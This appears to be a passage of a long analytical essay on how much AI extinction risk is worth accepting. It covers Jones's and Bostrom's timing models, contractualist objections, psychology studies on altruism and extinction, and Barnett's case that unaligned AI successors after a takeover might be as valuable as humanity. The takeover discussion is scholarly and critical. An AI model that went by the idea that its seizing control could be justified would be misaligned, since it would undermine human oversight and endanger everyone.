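The trade-off gets worse as people become richer, because extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. How quickly it worsens depends on a number economists call γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. With a 1% yearly risk, society should then run the system for 40 years, which would make people 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should run it for only four and a half years, which would raise consumption by 57% with a 4% chance of extinction. Jones says he made up these yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

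In Jones's second model, society takes a single gamble. He calculates the break-even risk, the highest chance of extinction at which the gamble is still worth taking, so he doesn't have to guess the actual risk. He compares fast growth with a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite, and also considers what happens if AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
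|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, consumption can provide only so much well-being, so even infinite wealth would justify little extinction risk. Longer life would justify far more. Jones says lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both affect a person's chance of being alive. In his model, halving the death rate would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if AI made nobody richer.

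Jones's planner also counts people born later, so the model doesn't strictly describe the interests of the living alone. If AI only makes people richer, giving more weight to the future lowers the break-even risk, because extinction destroys more. But if AI also makes people live longer, giving more weight to the future can raise the break-even risk above 90%, because later generations would live longer too.

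Jones leaves out the possibility of spending money or time to make AI safer. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) lists his newer paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk. Nick Bostrom's model, which counts only people who already exist, is mainly about time.

### Bostrom's risky operation

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes.

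He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everybody's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. They could then expect to live for about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is roughly 40. If success only increased the years left from 40 to 60, the limit would be 33%.

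But people can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

A remaining life expectancy of 40 years gives an *m*₀ of 2.5%. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, people should launch once it is down to about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, that would take about nine years. If research cuts the risk by nine tenths a year, they should wait less than two years, because the risk would soon be very low. If research cuts it by only a hundredth a year, they should launch immediately, because waiting would achieve little.

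Bostrom then makes the model more realistic by assuming that safety research will go fastest once researchers have a finished system to test. He concludes that it would often be best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A badly designed pause might, for example, push development into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or turn into a permanent ban.

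His death rate probably makes waiting look worse than it is. If 170,000 of eight billion people die each day, the yearly rate is about 0.8%, not his 2.5%. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, when most people alive now will die decades from now. At 0.8%, with research cutting the risk by a tenth a year, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%, not 19%. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, but the lower starting rate still makes a large difference to how long people should wait.

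Bostrom's conclusion is awkward for the claim that people who fear AI are selfish. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should take even bigger gambles. They could gain centuries of life and have no reason to care about later generations. Binder worries that spreading safety techniques could therefore sometimes increase the danger, presumably because selfish developers would use them to justify launching sooner. If he is right, someone who would rather die at the usual age than risk everyone else's future may be less selfish than someone hurrying to build AGI.

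### What a ten-year delay is worth

A simpler calculation shows what the decision to wait depends on. Let *p* be the chance that launching now kills everybody, *p′* the chance that launching later does, and *s* a person's chance of living through the wait. If success would bring a very long life, launching now gives that person a better chance of reaching it when

1 − *p* > *s* × (1 − *p′*).

Suppose the risk is 15% now and a woman has a 1% chance of dying each year. Her chance of surviving a ten-year delay is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. Launching now gives her an 85% chance of a very long life. Waiting gives her a better chance only if 0.904 × (1 − *p′*) is more than 0.85, where *p′* is the risk after the delay. The delay must therefore cut the risk from 15% to below about 6%.

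This example assumes that:

- failure kills everyone at once;
- success brings a very long life to everyone who is still alive, including people who are already old or ill;
- her yearly chance of death stays the same while she waits;
- she knows both risks;
- she cares only about her own chance of a very long life, so the ten years she lives while waiting count for nothing.

The last assumption matters less if success brings 1,400 years, because counting the ten years raises the limit only from 6% to about 7%. But if success raised her life expectancy from 100 years to only 200, as in Jones's example, waiting would be better for her whenever it cut the risk below about 11%.

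Diminishing returns to extra life also make waiting more attractive. Ten more years may add little to a life of many centuries, but they are worth a lot to somebody who would otherwise die today. Suppose the woman values the next ten years, in which her son will grow up, at a fifth of the whole long life that success would bring. If the launch fails after the delay, she will still have had those years, so she should accept the delay if it cuts the risk below about 9%. Bostrom includes diminishing returns in some of his models and finds that they lengthen the best delays without greatly changing his overall results. With the middle value he takes from studies of health decisions, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching falls only from 97% to about 93%.

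Some people think a life is complete at about seventy and that further years add little. If they are right, the case for hurrying is much weaker, because the young would risk losing a full life to gain years of little value. Bostrom suspects that people hold this view because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to cure. Even now, many old people don't share this view. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

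Concern for one's family can also change the answer. A grandmother with a 3% yearly chance of death has only a 74% chance of surviving a ten-year delay, so for her own sake she should prefer to launch now at a 15% risk, even if waiting would remove the risk entirely. But suppose she has two young grandchildren, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of death, and cares about each of them as much as herself. The three people's combined chances of survival then favor the delay if it cuts the risk below about 6%.

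Bostrom replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, so concern for family may roughly cancel out. This seems right if everybody cares equally in both directions, but many parents would rather die for their children than have their children die for them. People may also care about something beyond their family members' chances. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* grants that people may simply want the world not to end.

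### Who may take the gamble

A man with a failing heart who chooses a risky operation is deciding only for himself. Launching a superintelligence would be more like a surgeon operating on everyone in the hospital, including visitors, because some of the patients had asked for it. Most of the people whose lives were at stake would not have agreed to it.

In the same example, the answer also depends on a person's chance of dying each year, as the table shows. The third column gives the level to which a ten-year delay must lower the risk, from 15%, to be worthwhile. The last column gives the highest risk at which a person should still launch now, even if waiting ten years would eliminate the risk.

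| Yearly chance of death | Chance of surviving ten years | Delay pays if it cuts a 15% risk to below | Launch now, even if waiting removes all risk, at up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 14% | 1% |
| 1% | 90% | 6% | 10% |
| 2.5% | 78% | never pays | 22% |
| 10% | 35% | never pays | 65% |

Judged by their own interests alone, a healthy student in the first row should accept a ten-year delay for a small improvement in safety, while a very ill man in the last row should prefer an immediate launch that would probably kill them both. Jones points out that poor people also have reason to accept larger risks than rich people do, because they have more to gain from a rise in living standards. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the interests of the worse off, who include many of the old, the ill and the poor, would favour an earlier launch.

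A contractualist would ask whether the student could reasonably reject a principle that allowed developers to take a 15% chance of killing him. It seems he could, since he has most of his life ahead of him and would lose little by waiting. But the ill man can complain about a principle that makes everybody wait, because he will probably die before the delay is over. Neither man agreed to the policy that would put him at risk.

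If killing people is worse than failing to save them, the student has the stronger complaint. Most people would not let a hospital test a drug on the whole town without permission, even if the drug were some patients' only hope. But a rule against ever imposing risks without consent would go too far, because it would forbid aeroplanes to fly over houses. People generally accept risks like that because they are tiny and nearly everyone benefits from living in a society that allows them. A 15% chance of killing everyone is not tiny, and a majority vote for it would not obviously give the majority a right to risk the lives of those who voted against it.

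Contractualists also disagree about whether to judge a risk by people's prospects beforehand or by what eventually happens to them. A person considering their prospects might accept a small risk for a large benefit. But if we judge by what happens, a failed launch leaves eight billion people dead, and their complaint is no weaker because each had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying. The difficulty with always judging by the worst result is that we could hardly allow anyone to drive.

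A calculation based only on each person's chances also gives the same result for a risk of extinction as for the certain death of an equal share of the population. Bostrom says in a note that one could replace the chance of extinction in his model with the expected share of the population that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the rest 1,400 years each would then be about as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Jones likewise treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. He notes that many people feel the two are different and would accept less risk of extinction as a result, which self-interest alone can't explain.

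Bostrom says at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that anyone deciding which timing is best overall would have to consider other important factors besides the interests of living people. When a critic in the discussion of the paper objected that such a narrow standard obviously shouldn't guide society's decisions, someone replied that governments usually apply a narrower one, giving little weight even to living people in other countries. That may be true, but it is as much a reason to criticise governments as to accept the standard.

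Some people object to the gamble even for the sake of the living. Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, finds the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that the race towards superintelligence may kill him before he is 65. Someone his age has more to gain from new medicine than a student does, so age alone can't explain why he and Bostrom disagree. They may also differ about how large the risk is, or about whether anyone is entitled to take it for others.

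Wanting to live would be reason enough for the student, the ill man and Häggström to reject a principle that let machines kill them. But the same wish gives the student a reason to delay the launch and the ill man a reason to hurry it. To decide how much risk of extinction to accept, they would need to agree on how to share danger fairly among the living, and on whether anyone else's interests count.

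## What experiments show about people's motives

The student who wants to delay a launch and the ill man who wants to hurry it may each be thinking only of himself, or of other people as well. Calling someone selfish is partly a factual claim about their motives, and psychologists can test such claims. Butler attacked psychological egoism by analysing happiness. In 1981 the social psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tried to test the theory in a laboratory.

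### Whether anyone helps for another's sake

Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is that when we feel empathy for somebody in need, we want to help them for their own sake. An egoist can reply that watching someone suffer is unpleasant, so perhaps we help in order to end our own distress, as Lincoln said he did with the piglets. The two explanations predict different behavior when people can end their distress more easily by leaving than by helping. Leaving would satisfy someone who only wants peace of mind, but not someone who wants the suffering to stop.

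In the experiment described in *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification*, women watched on a monitor as a young woman called Elaine seemed to receive uncomfortable electric shocks. They did not know that Elaine was fictional. When she turned out to be especially sensitive to the shocks, the experimenters asked each participant to take her place. To vary empathy, they told some participants that Elaine's values and interests were very similar to their own, and told others that these were very different. To vary the ease of escape, they told some that they could leave if they refused, and others that they would have to stay and watch. *The Development of Altruism with Special Reference to Human Relationships* reports the shares of participants who agreed to help.

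| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

The women who thought Elaine was unlike them behaved much as the egoist would expect. Most helped if they would otherwise have to watch, but only 18% helped if they could leave. Among the women who thought she was like them, 91% helped when they could leave and 82% when they would otherwise have to watch. Each group had only eleven women, so the gap between 91% and 82% is one person, but the gap between 18% and 91% is eight people, which is harder to put down to chance.

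People who leave the room can still get a bad reputation, though. *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* describes an egoist explanation in which people have learned that others blame them if they feel empathy and don't help. To test this, experimenters gave people a chance to spend time with a lonely young woman. They told some to imagine how she felt and others to stay objective, and they varied whether anyone else would know what the participants did. If people only wanted to avoid blame, empathy should not have affected their choice when nobody else would know, but it did. Batson and his colleagues also tested whether people help to avoid guilt, which they could still feel after leaving, by giving them good excuses for not helping. Those who felt empathy still tended to help.

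Other critics have looked at how empathy affects people's idea of themselves. May notes that the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues defended a version of the view that we love our own likeness in others. Batson had raised participants' empathy by making Elaine seem similar to them, which might also have made them see less of a difference between her and themselves. But a woman who really confused herself with Elaine would have had no reason to swap places with her. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* offers a more believable version, in which people help because they come to see the other person as a fellow member of a group. That motive would be closer to the bus driver's loyalty than to egoism.

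*Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* reports a later experiment using a dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to share with another, who has no say. The researchers expected players to give more after an exercise in taking the other person's perspective, but the exercise had no effect on giving. This is evidence against the idea that empathy makes people generous in general. It tells us less about Batson's hypothesis, which concerns people in need, like Elaine, rather than strangers who might go home with less money.

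May cites findings that children as young as 14 months will spontaneously help someone they think needs it, probably before they could have learned that helping benefits them. The simpler explanation seems to be that they want to help, though May allows that an egoist could say we are born believing that concern for others will benefit us.

These experiments don't strictly disprove psychological egoism, since its defenders can always propose another hidden benefit. But each new proposal has to explain why people behave as if they cared about someone else, and these explanations have become less plausible than the view that people do care.

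The experiments don't show that empathy motivates people who fear extinction, because Elaine was one woman in visible pain, while the people of 2300 can't be seen or identified. The women were also more willing to help someone like themselves, which gives some support to critics who accuse people of bias, but not to those who accuse them of selfishness.

### How people judge the end of humanity

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the public about a version of Parfit's three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Parfit had used 99%, but the researchers thought people would find recovery more believable if a fifth of humanity survived.

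Schubert and his colleagues asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. As with Parfit's two wars, anyone who counts only deaths should choose the first difference, and anyone who cares most about the lost future should choose the second. The researchers describe people who choose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

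The researchers randomly gave participants different versions of the question. One version was about zebras instead of humans. In another, the catastrophes made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct. In a fourth, humanity would, if it survived, live for a very long time without war, crime or depression, in a world better than today's in every conceivable way. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected. The full samples were 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students, and the students saw only two versions.

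| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long future | 50% | 39% | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Without a prompt, most people responded more to the deaths than to the lost future. Self-interest could explain this, because people who thought only of their own chances of dying would give the same answer. But a majority in both countries also thought the first 80% of zebra deaths made the greater difference, so people can respond this way to deaths that don't include their own. Schubert and colleagues think that participants focused on the human victims because they felt strongly for them.

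People were more inclined to see extinction as a special loss, beyond the individual deaths, when the species was zebras than when it was humans. This is also a difficulty for the view that loyalty to our own species drives people's reactions, since we might expect such loyalty to have the opposite effect. The result doesn't mean that people thought it worse to lose zebras than humans, only that the survival of the species mattered more, relative to the individual deaths, in their judgments about zebras.

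The sterilisation version is closest to Shiller's gradual replacement, because nobody dies early. The share who found extinction uniquely bad doubled in Britain, but the rise in the American sample was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.059). Even in Britain, slightly more than half thought sterilising the first 80% made the greater difference. They might still have been thinking of the living, because billions of people who wanted children would be unable to have them, and this version has no equivalent of Glover's drug to take away their distress.

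The very good future had by far the largest effect, which self-interest explains poorly. Participants faced the same chance of dying as in the basic version, and they could not have expected to live through most of a very long future. It is less clear which part of that future moved them, because this version also said, unlike the others, that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some people may have responded to the happy lives, as in the argument from additional lives, and others to the lost culture.

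A smaller study of 183 Americans suggests that people do not strongly accept the first step of that argument. When asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, participants averaged 4.45 on a scale where 4 was the midpoint and 7 meant "definitely better". But those who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse (a correlation of 0.51).

Schubert and colleagues also questioned 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of those who ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version. They may have taken up the cause because they already thought this, or they may have learned to think it from others in the movement. Either way, people who considered only their own chances of survival would answer differently.

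A sizeable minority of people don't think human extinction would be bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed two American samples (185 and 251 people) and a Chinese sample (143 people). Between 66% and 70% said human extinction would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The American participants who rated a list of reasons gave the most support to the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. On average, people thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but they tended to consider both bad.

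These are mostly not selfish reasons, although people may prefer to give a pollster respectable ones. A list of reasons also reminds people of considerations they might not have thought of, as the reminder of the long future did in the earlier study. That may be why progress and future generations were such popular reasons here, whereas the basic version of the three outcomes drew attention mainly to the deaths.

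### Favouring humans over animals and robots

Psychologists have tried to measure speciesism. Lucius Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber developed a Speciesism Scale with six statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One, as quoted in *Speciesism in AI* (2025), is "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to". Another is that chimpanzees should have basic legal rights, and agreeing with it lowers the score. A person's speciesism score is the average across all six.

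In *The Psychology of Speciesism*, Caviola reports that people who score higher on speciesism tend to be more racist, sexist and homophobic, and more inclined to believe that stronger groups should dominate weaker ones. They also tend to show less empathy and less open-minded thinking. Men score higher than women, but age and education make no difference. The scores also predict behaviour. People with higher scores were more willing to spend time helping the homeless than helping to establish basic rights for chimpanzees, and more likely to choose a charity for dogs over one for pigs.

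One of his findings fits Williams's account of how people think. Participants were much more willing to help a severely mentally disabled human than a chimpanzee, even if they believed that the chimpanzee was more intelligent and could suffer more. For them, "it's a human being" seems to have been a reason in itself. But the link with racism fits Singer's suspicion that species loyalty and racial prejudice have common roots.

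Caviola calls his research "purely descriptive", though he adds that people who reject racism might wonder whether speciesism is wrong too. The correlation can't settle whether it is. People who are very loyal to their friends may also be more inclined to hire them over better candidates, but that doesn't make friendship a vice. A bad motive also doesn't make a claim false. A man who reports a gas leak only because he is worried about his own flat may be right that the whole building is in danger.

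The scale also measures something narrower than loyalty to humanity. A vegetarian who supports rights for chimpanzees could score close to 1 and still be horrified that the last baby had been born. We also couldn't infer from her score whether she would let machines replace us.

*Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) comes closer to that question. Across six experiments, participants treated robots differently from humans even when the robots were indistinguishable from people. They thought the robots lacked consciousness and a soul because the machines were not biological organisms. Reminding participants of a robot's advantages, such as a superior memory, did not remove the effect.

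"Speciesism" may be the wrong word for this attitude, because it rests on a belief that a mind can't be made of silicon. People who think so may be too sure of it, but Shiller would have to persuade them to drop that belief before he could fairly accuse them of neglecting anyone's interests.

### Whether people would accept replacement

No good survey appears to have asked the public or AI researchers directly whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. The closest is probably a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 American adults. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 67% of them viewed an AI-run future negatively, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. Fear of being killed can't easily explain these answers, because the poll asked about the futures that AI companies hope for, not ones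 in which everybody dies.

Other kinds of self-interest might. In the same poll, 65% opposed a world without work, and some of them may have been thinking of their own wages and status. Teslo thinks people sense that they would lose control over their lives and the leverage their labour now gives them. She may be right, but people who dislike being ruled by machines could still hold any view about whether machines should inherit the planet after we are gone.

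Many more polls ask how afraid people are or how likely they think a disaster is. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports median estimates of 5% and 10% on two questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises a later survey of 2,778 researchers as possibly biased towards alarm. Even an accurate estimate would not show people's motives, because a researcher who puts the chance at 10% may dread the outcome or look forward to it.

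*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed about 500 AI researchers, as well as members of the public, on a more moral question, whether society should protect the welfare of humans, animals, and AI systems with and without subjective experience. But someone may want to protect the welfare of conscious machines, as they might want to protect whales, without wanting them to replace us.

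Researchers could usefully apply the method of the extinction studies to a future in which machines gradually replace humans, randomly varying whether the machines are conscious, whether anyone uses force, and whether the machines carry on human projects. If people objected only when the machines were not conscious, they would probably be worried about a planet without conscious beings. If they also objected to conscious machines, loyalty to humans would be a more likely explanation, provided that they believed the machines were conscious. The robot experiments suggest that many would not believe this. Researchers could also include the comparison that Hiller wanted, between living on without successors and dying at the usual age with them.

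The answers would still be about an imaginary case, and small changes in a question can make people look much more or less concerned. In one of the samples that Coleman and colleagues studied, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind law and order and just ahead of transport. Neither group had to give anything up. The women in Batson's experiment believed they would really receive the shocks, which makes their choices better evidence of what they wanted. Nobody can run such an experiment on human extinction, but researchers could study whether people will give up their own money to prevent disasters unlikely to happen in their lifetimes.

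## Whether machine successors would make up for human extinction

Better surveys could show why people object to being replaced, but not whether a future of machines would be worse than a future of humans. People who count everyone's interests equally disagree about that. Some think extinction by machines would be about as bad as extinction by an asteroid. Others think the machines might make up for most of what was lost, or even improve on it.

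### An asteroid and a takeover

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has criticised a common argument for delaying advanced AI. According to this argument, AI might kill us or permanently take control from us, and a delay would give researchers time to make it safer. If humanity lost its future, an astronomical number of good lives would never be lived, whereas a delay of a few decades would only make those lives start a little later. The argument concludes that it is worth waiting a long time to reduce the risk even slightly.

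Barnett accepts that this reasoning works for an asteroid strike, which would leave nobody to build a civilisation. But in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he points out that AIs that did not share human preferences would probably build a civilisation after taking over. They might spread through the galaxy and enjoy getting what they wanted. An impartial utilitarian counts a machine's happiness for as much as a human's, so she can't treat a takeover like an asteroid strike unless she has reason to think the machines' future would be worth much less than ours. If machines could produce more happiness from the same resources, she might even have to prefer them.

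Barnett says that people who argue for delay rarely give such a reason. He concludes that their case seems to rest on a wish to preserve the human species for its own sake, which he calls "human species preservationism" and considers speciesist. He compares it to the attitude of a nationalist who cares more about his nation's survival than about the welfare of its people.

Barnett is right that the argument about the asteroid doesn't automatically apply to machines. But people can believe a machine future would be worth less even if they haven't defended that belief well. Suppose a woman wants to delay AI because she thinks the machines would probably feel nothing. If she would drop her objection on learning that they would be conscious, kind and happy, she wasn't trying to preserve the species for its own sake. Barnett accepts that someone could make a consistent utilitarian case of this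 kind, and complains only that few people have.

Barnett also compares a machine takeover to the ordinary succession of generations. Everyone now alive will die, and people with somewhat different values will inherit the world. If we can accept that, he asks, why would it be so much worse for machines to inherit it? One answer is that new generations don't usually kill the old ones to take their place. Barnett agrees that the killing would be terrible, so his question is about the world that comes afterwards. How well the comparison holds for that world depends on how much the machines would have in common with us, which his critics think he overestimates.

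### What Barnett says about the living

Barnett thinks human extinction would be bad mainly because everyone alive at the time would die. But he doesn't think this would be far worse than billions of people dying of age and disease over several decades, which will happen anyway. He argues that if advanced AI could cure those diseases, concern for the living is often a reason to develop it sooner.

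He illustrates this with a ten-year pause that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. About 8.3% of the world's population would die during the pause, so the average person's risk of dying in that time is much larger than the one percentage point of risk the pause removes. But using this figure assumes that AI would prevent all those deaths from the day it launched, including deaths from car crashes and wars. The average also leaves out differences between people, such as the student and the ill man.

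Barnett doubts that most people care much about the human species. He imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, after which conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, and then new biological humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the utopia, even though it ends in human extinction.

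They probably would, but this shows only that they wouldn't make that sacrifice to save the species. Most people wouldn't accept two years of torture to save the Amazon rainforest either, and many of them still care about it. A better test would offer a choice between a hundred good years followed by the aliens and ninety-five good years followed by more humans.

Barnett describes himself as partial towards his family, his friends and many other living people, and impartial towards people who don't exist yet. A critic replied that it is odd to limit partiality to people who are already alive. The critic argued that we inherit obligations from the past and have obligations to the next few generations, so we have no right to give those generations' influence to machines. An impartialist wouldn't accept this argument, since it gives human heirs a special claim. But favouring human heirs is no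 more arbitrary than favouring living strangers, as Barnett does.

### Whether the machines would be conscious

If the machines were not conscious, most utilitarians would think their civilisation worthless, however much it built. Barnett thinks they probably would be conscious. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, he says, it is probably not rare or special. He adds that many leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, not by what the mind is made of. A machine with a silly goal could still be conscious, and one that wanted only to make paperclips might take as much satisfaction in a new paperclip as a man takes in a luxury watch.

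The octopus example suggests that consciousness doesn't need a brain like ours, but not that it can exist without a brain, since octopuses and humans both have nervous systems made of living cells and both evolved to stay alive. The theories are more relevant, but philosophers still disagree about which of them is true.

Barnett also points out that some utilitarians care about satisfied preferences, whether or not anyone feels satisfied. On their view, unconscious machines could matter too. A critic asked whether a thermostat or a plant that grows towards the light would then have preferences. Barnett replied that future AIs would have much more complex preferences than either, because companies will have strong economic reasons to build AIs that behave like people. That may be so, but a preference that nobody feels doesn't obviously matter just because it is complex.

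Another critic said that it is a strong claim that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as ours, and that Barnett can't shift the burden of proof by calling doubters speciesists. Barnett answered that the machines' future might be much worse or much better than ours, so we should suspend judgment until we know more.

But suspending judgment is different from treating the two futures as equally good. A doctor who doesn't know whether a new drug is better or worse than the old one shouldn't conclude that it makes no difference which she prescribes. If the new drug's effects are permanent and the old one's are not, she has good reason to wait for the trial results.

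### What the machines would care about

Even if the machines are conscious, they could use the universe badly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this possibility in a 2018 essay that *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* discusses. He separates two easily confused questions, whether it would be wrong to mistreat an AI and whether it would be good if that AI inherited the future. A cruel dictator feels pain like anyone else, and we shouldn't torture him, but we wouldn't want him to decide what happens to the galaxy.

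Christiano thinks many people view AI favourably because they compare it to children, who will go out into the world and make their own strange kind of art. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he suggests that comparing it to a corporation would be just as accurate. We should then imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. The result might have some value, but we could hardly count on it.

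Barnett replies that developers will train AIs largely on human writing, so the AIs will pick up human ideas about what is worth having, even if they don't copy our preferences exactly. He adds that, for a utilitarian, humans set a low standard for AIs to meet. Few people want to fill the universe with happy beings. Most spend their money on themselves and their families, and people breed animals mostly to eat them. Machines that cared less about preserving wild land might build computers there that ran enormous numbers of happy minds.

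A reader named Rohin answered with a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and one of them is his. Humans hold a thousand of these, including his, and an AI that served humanity would give each of the thousand equal weight, so his would get a thousandth. But if an unaligned AI's values came at random from the whole million, he could expect his values to get only a millionth. So from his point of view, human control is a thousand times better, even though most humans don't agree with him. A utilitarian can put utilitarianism in place of Rohin's values and reach the same conclusion.

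This result depends on the assumption that an AI's values would be drawn at random. If training on human writing gave an AI half its values from the thousand that humans hold and half at random, Rohin's values would get about one two-thousandth of the weight on average, and human control would be only about twice as good as AI control. The comparison therefore depends on how much of our values training passes on. Barnett is more optimistic about this than Rohin, but neither has measured it.

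Barnett objected that future humans may not share Rohin's values either, since utilitarianism barely existed five hundred years ago. The reply was that, because we share so much of our background with future humans, we will still have much more in common with them than with unaligned AIs. This seems likely for the next few generations. It is less certain for people living a million years from now, who may differ from us as much as some machines would.

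Another reader, Ryan, argued that what most people or machines want matters less than what a generous minority would do. Suppose 99% of a civilisation's resources go to ordinary consumption, which produces one unit of value per unit of resources. If the other 1% goes to people who try to create the best lives they can, and who produce a thousand units of value per unit of resources, that 1% produces about ten times as much value as the rest. Ryan expects thoughtful humans, after reflection, to agree with him more than AIs that had seized control would.

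Barnett sees no reason why happiness created out of generosity should be more intense than happiness created for oneself. An AI that wanted to feel wonderful could make itself feel wonderful. Ryan's best answer is that a selfish being has no reason to create billions of others, whereas someone who wants there to be more good lives does. But the claim that such people would be more common among humans than among machines is a guess, and Barnett thinks unaligned AIs might be more utilitarian than we are.

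### An expected-value calculation

We can see how much depends on such guesses by putting numbers on them. Let a future under human control be worth 1. Let *c* be our credence that the machine successors would be conscious, and let *v* be the value of their future, compared with ours, if they are. If their future is worth nothing when they aren't conscious, its expected value is

*c* × *v*.

This exceeds 1 when *v* is greater than 1/*c*.

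| Credence that the successors are conscious | Their future beats ours if *v* is more than |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 |
| 70% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 100 |

Even the last row may not protect a sceptic's position, because someone who adds up happiness can easily imagine a *v* of 100. A planet that feeds ten billion humans might be able to power a trillion machine minds. But *v* could also be negative. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and a superintelligence indifferent to suffering might build workers that felt pain if that made them work better. Suppose we are 80% confident that the machines would be conscious, and think that if they are, their future is equally likely to be worth 2 or −1. The average is 0.5, so the expected value is only 0.4.

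The human future is uncertain too, because humans who stayed in control would probably also build a great many machine minds. Barnett thinks that whether those minds were conscious would depend mainly on which kind did the work most cheaply, as it would after a takeover. Suppose that 99% of the value of a human-led future would come from machines if they were conscious, and that we give this a 10% chance. The human-led future is then worth 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.109, while the machine future is worth 0.1 × *v*. The machine future is now better if *v* is above about 1.1, rather than 10. A human-led civilisation might avoid this result by finding out which minds were conscious and building only those, but then we would need to know how likely it was to do so.

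Barnett's appeal to ignorance doesn't give a neutral answer either. Suppose we know only that the machines' future would be either ten times as good as ours or a tenth as good, with equal odds. If ours is worth 1, theirs is worth 5.05 on average, so we should welcome them. But if we instead set the value of their future at 1, ours is worth 5.05 on average, so we should resist them. The conclusion therefore depends on which future we use as the unit. To choose between the two conclusions, we would need some idea of how good at least one of the futures would be.

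Small errors in estimating *c* × *v* matter as well. Someone who judges outcomes by total happiness might expect a human-led future to contain a trillion good lives. If *c* × *v* is 0.99, a takeover would lose the equivalent of ten billion of those lives, more than everyone now alive, and if it is 1.01, a takeover would gain as many. On her view, whether a takeover is a gain or a loss therefore depends on the second decimal place of a number that nobody knows even roughly.

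### Waiting to find out

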